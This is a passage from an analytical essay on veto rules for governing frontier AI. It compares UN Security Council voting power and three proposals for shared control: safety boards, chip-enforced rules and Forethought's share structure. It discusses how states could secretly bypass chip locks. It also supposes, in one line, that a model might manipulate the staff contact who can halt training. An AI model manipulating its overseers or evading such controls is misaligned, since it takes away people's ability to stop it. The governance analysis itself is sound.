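Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people, varying the voting rule and whether they could deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but group decisions departed from its predictions, so it seems less reliable for judging whether unanimity would do worse than another rule in practice.

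A company can protect itself most easily by having reviewers record their findings before seeing anyone else's, then discuss them before voting. A reviewer who hides a bad result because she trusts her colleagues deprives them of evidence they may need.

### Five vetoes in the UN Security Council

The best-known body in which several members each hold a veto is the United Nations Security Council. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A substantive decision needs nine yes votes and no permanent member voting against it. Without the vetoes, the ten elected members could pass a decision that all five permanent members opposed.

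The Shapley–Shubik index can measure how much power the vetoes shift from elected to permanent members. An elected member is pivotal only when it is the ninth to join and the eight before it include all five permanent members. The chance of being ninth out of 15 is one in 15. There are 3,003 ways to choose which eight of the other 14 members come first, and 84 of them include all five permanent members. Multiplying 1/15 by 84/3,003 gives each elected member an index of about 0.19 per cent.

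| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | All ten elected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, no vetoes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67% |
| Nine votes, five vetoes | 19.6% | 0.19% | 1.9% |

A permanent member of the UN Security Council is about ten times as powerful as an elected one on the Banzhaf index, and about a hundred times as powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index. Neither index accounts for the Council's practice of letting a decision pass when a permanent member abstains. Both also understate what the elected members can do together, because any seven of them can block a decision by denying it a ninth vote.

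The vetoes make it much harder for the Council to act. If every combination of yes and no votes were equally likely, the Council would approve 2.6 per cent of proposals, compared with 30 per cent if no member had a veto.

Giving an AI body vetoes like the Council's would produce a very cautious regime if the body had to approve each release, but a very permissive one if it had to order dangerous models withdrawn. In the second case, the United States and China would each have reason to veto orders against their own developers.

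### Three designs for shared control

Proposals for sharing control of frontier AI attach the veto to different decisions. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gives a safety board power over each stage. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would have several states jointly set rules that the AI chips themselves enforce. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led project of democratic countries, with votes in proportion to investment.

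| | Hastings-Woodhouse | Aarne and Petrie | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent? | Each checkpoint in a model's development | Each change to the chips' rules | Major decisions, including deployment and release of weights |
| Who may block? | A minority of the board large enough to prevent a supermajority | Any approving state, or a group of them under a k-of-n rule | The US, holders of more than a third of the votes, or four of the nine founders |
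| What is the default? | The model goes no further | The chips lock, or return to a basic set of rules | No deployment |
| How does deadlock end? | No special rule; the team can bring a better safety case | A majority can extend the current rules | No special rule |

The technical team must present a safety case to the safety board before it begins training, after the first phase of training, before internal deployment, and whenever it wants to give the model more access. The board approves each step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't set the board's size, but she cites as templates two American nuclear safety bodies, each with up to five members. If a five-member board needed four votes to approve a step, any two members could block it, which is the rule that did best in the error table.

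She also gives technical staff a short-lived veto. Anyone who suspects imminent danger could halt a training run by alerting a single contact, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The contact would have no dealings with the model, so that it could not manipulate him. The board would decide whether to resume, and she suggests requiring a supermajority for that too. With hundreds of staff able to stop work, false alarms would be common, but most would delay work by only about an hour. She acknowledges the risk of sabotage and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

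The President could also order a halt, and would nominate the board's members if the project followed the nuclear examples. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Other countries would have no say, although a dangerous model could harm them too.

Aarne and Petrie propose a veto over changes to general rules stored in AI chips, not over individual releases. A special processor on each chip would accept new rules only with the digital signatures of the approving states, probably a few major powers or blocs. In the basic version, all of them must sign. This protects each state from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide whether any new restrictions are adopted.

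Expiry dates change that balance. Each set of rules would last for perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if no new set replaced it, so an approver could stop everyone's AI work by refusing to sign. As in the setter model, this gives most leverage to whoever minds the default least, such as a state that has secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the current rules. That reduces the holdout's power, but a group of states could then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

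The alternative is a k-of-n rule, under which a change needs k of the n votes and n − k + 1 votes can block it. (The paper gives n − k, which is one too few.) For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, any four can block it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept a rule that let others outvote it, because the others could write restrictions that mainly hurt that state's chips or models.

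A baseline ruleset might make this more acceptable. If a set of rules expired, chips would return to permanent, stricter rules that still allowed small computations and perhaps running approved models. A deadlock would then halt frontier research without shutting down hospitals and businesses that use existing AI. But the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and major states would probably refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely.

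### Applying the redundancy test to Forethought's shares

Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52 per cent of the project's equity. The other eight founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules on training, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

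The United States has at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it can make ordinary decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The other parties together have at most 48 per cent, so they can't pass either kind of decision without the United States, and a separate American veto would be redundant.

More importantly, the United States could win the vote even if every other founder objected. It needs 14.7 percentage points from others to reach two thirds. The eight other founders together have barely more than that, but countries that bought shares later could also provide the votes.

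Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That means six of the nine, so the United States needs five others and any four founders can block. The vote alone guarantees the support of only one founder, the United States. However, the draft treaty in the same document requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' condition. If governments signed that text, the other founders would lose their strongest protection.

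Non-voting shares create another weakness. If the project counts only voting shares, the United States could decide everything alone once non-voting holders owned 22 per cent of the equity, because its 52 per cent would be two thirds of the remaining 78. It could also do so on the first day if nobody had yet bought any of the 23 per cent and unsold shares didn't count. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the quota at two thirds of all equity, sold or unsold.

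This imbalance is partly deliberate. Forethought argues that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes American participation more likely and the project less bureaucratic. A few decisions may be enough if they are the right ones, and deployment is one of the few. But without the founders' condition, the other founders could have almost no influence over deployment.

The plan takes its voting system from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so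 the European members could block these decisions if they voted together.

Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks, which the AGI proposal lacks. For decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions by only 60 days unless at least one of those three countries also objected. In practice members made most decisions unanimously, so the rule may have worked mainly by discouraging Europe from holding out.

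A similar rule for AI would favour whoever wanted to launch, because waiting would lower the number of votes needed. That might suit a dispute over contracts, but for a dangerous model it would be safer to send the dispute to new testers after 60 days without reducing the votes required.

### When a party can leave and release alone

A member that has its own copy of the model and can run it without the others can ignore their votes. The reported test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, without clearance from the joint Deployment Safety Board, was a small example. A member will compare what it loses by accepting a veto with what it loses by leaving. If membership is worth $100 million to a developer and a blocked launch is worth $150 million, the developer has reason to leave, and the others may relax their objections to keep it from leaving.

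Aarne and Petrie model the same choice for two rival states. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or a catastrophe that harms both sides at 0. If a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, leaving first has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × p, where p is the leaving state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Leaving is better than cooperating only if p is above 74 per cent.

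That result is encouraging but sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth half as much as cooperation, the limit in their main example falls from 74 to 61 per cent. A state that thought it was well ahead might easily put its chances higher than that.

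The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the voting rule. If the other parties quickly notice a departure and respond, leaving first brings little advantage. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on inspection may be more stable than one enforced by chips, because a state that bypasses the restrictions on its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. But enforcement by chips makes it harder to abandon an agreement suddenly.

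To discourage members from leaving, Forethought proposes that countries that train frontier models without permission lose their share of the profits and all AI-related trade with members. To restrain the United States, the project would split the encrypted weights among the nine founders, if this proves technically possible, so that nobody could use them without the consent of six. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, every founder would in effect have a veto over the whole project, with the same risk of false alarms as in the error table.

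Splitting the weights is the stronger safeguard because it works before a member leaves. If five members each keep a complete copy of an unsafe model and their agreement collapses, any one of them can release it. The chance that someone does rises from 0.03 per cent (the top row of the error table) to 67 per cent (the bottom row).
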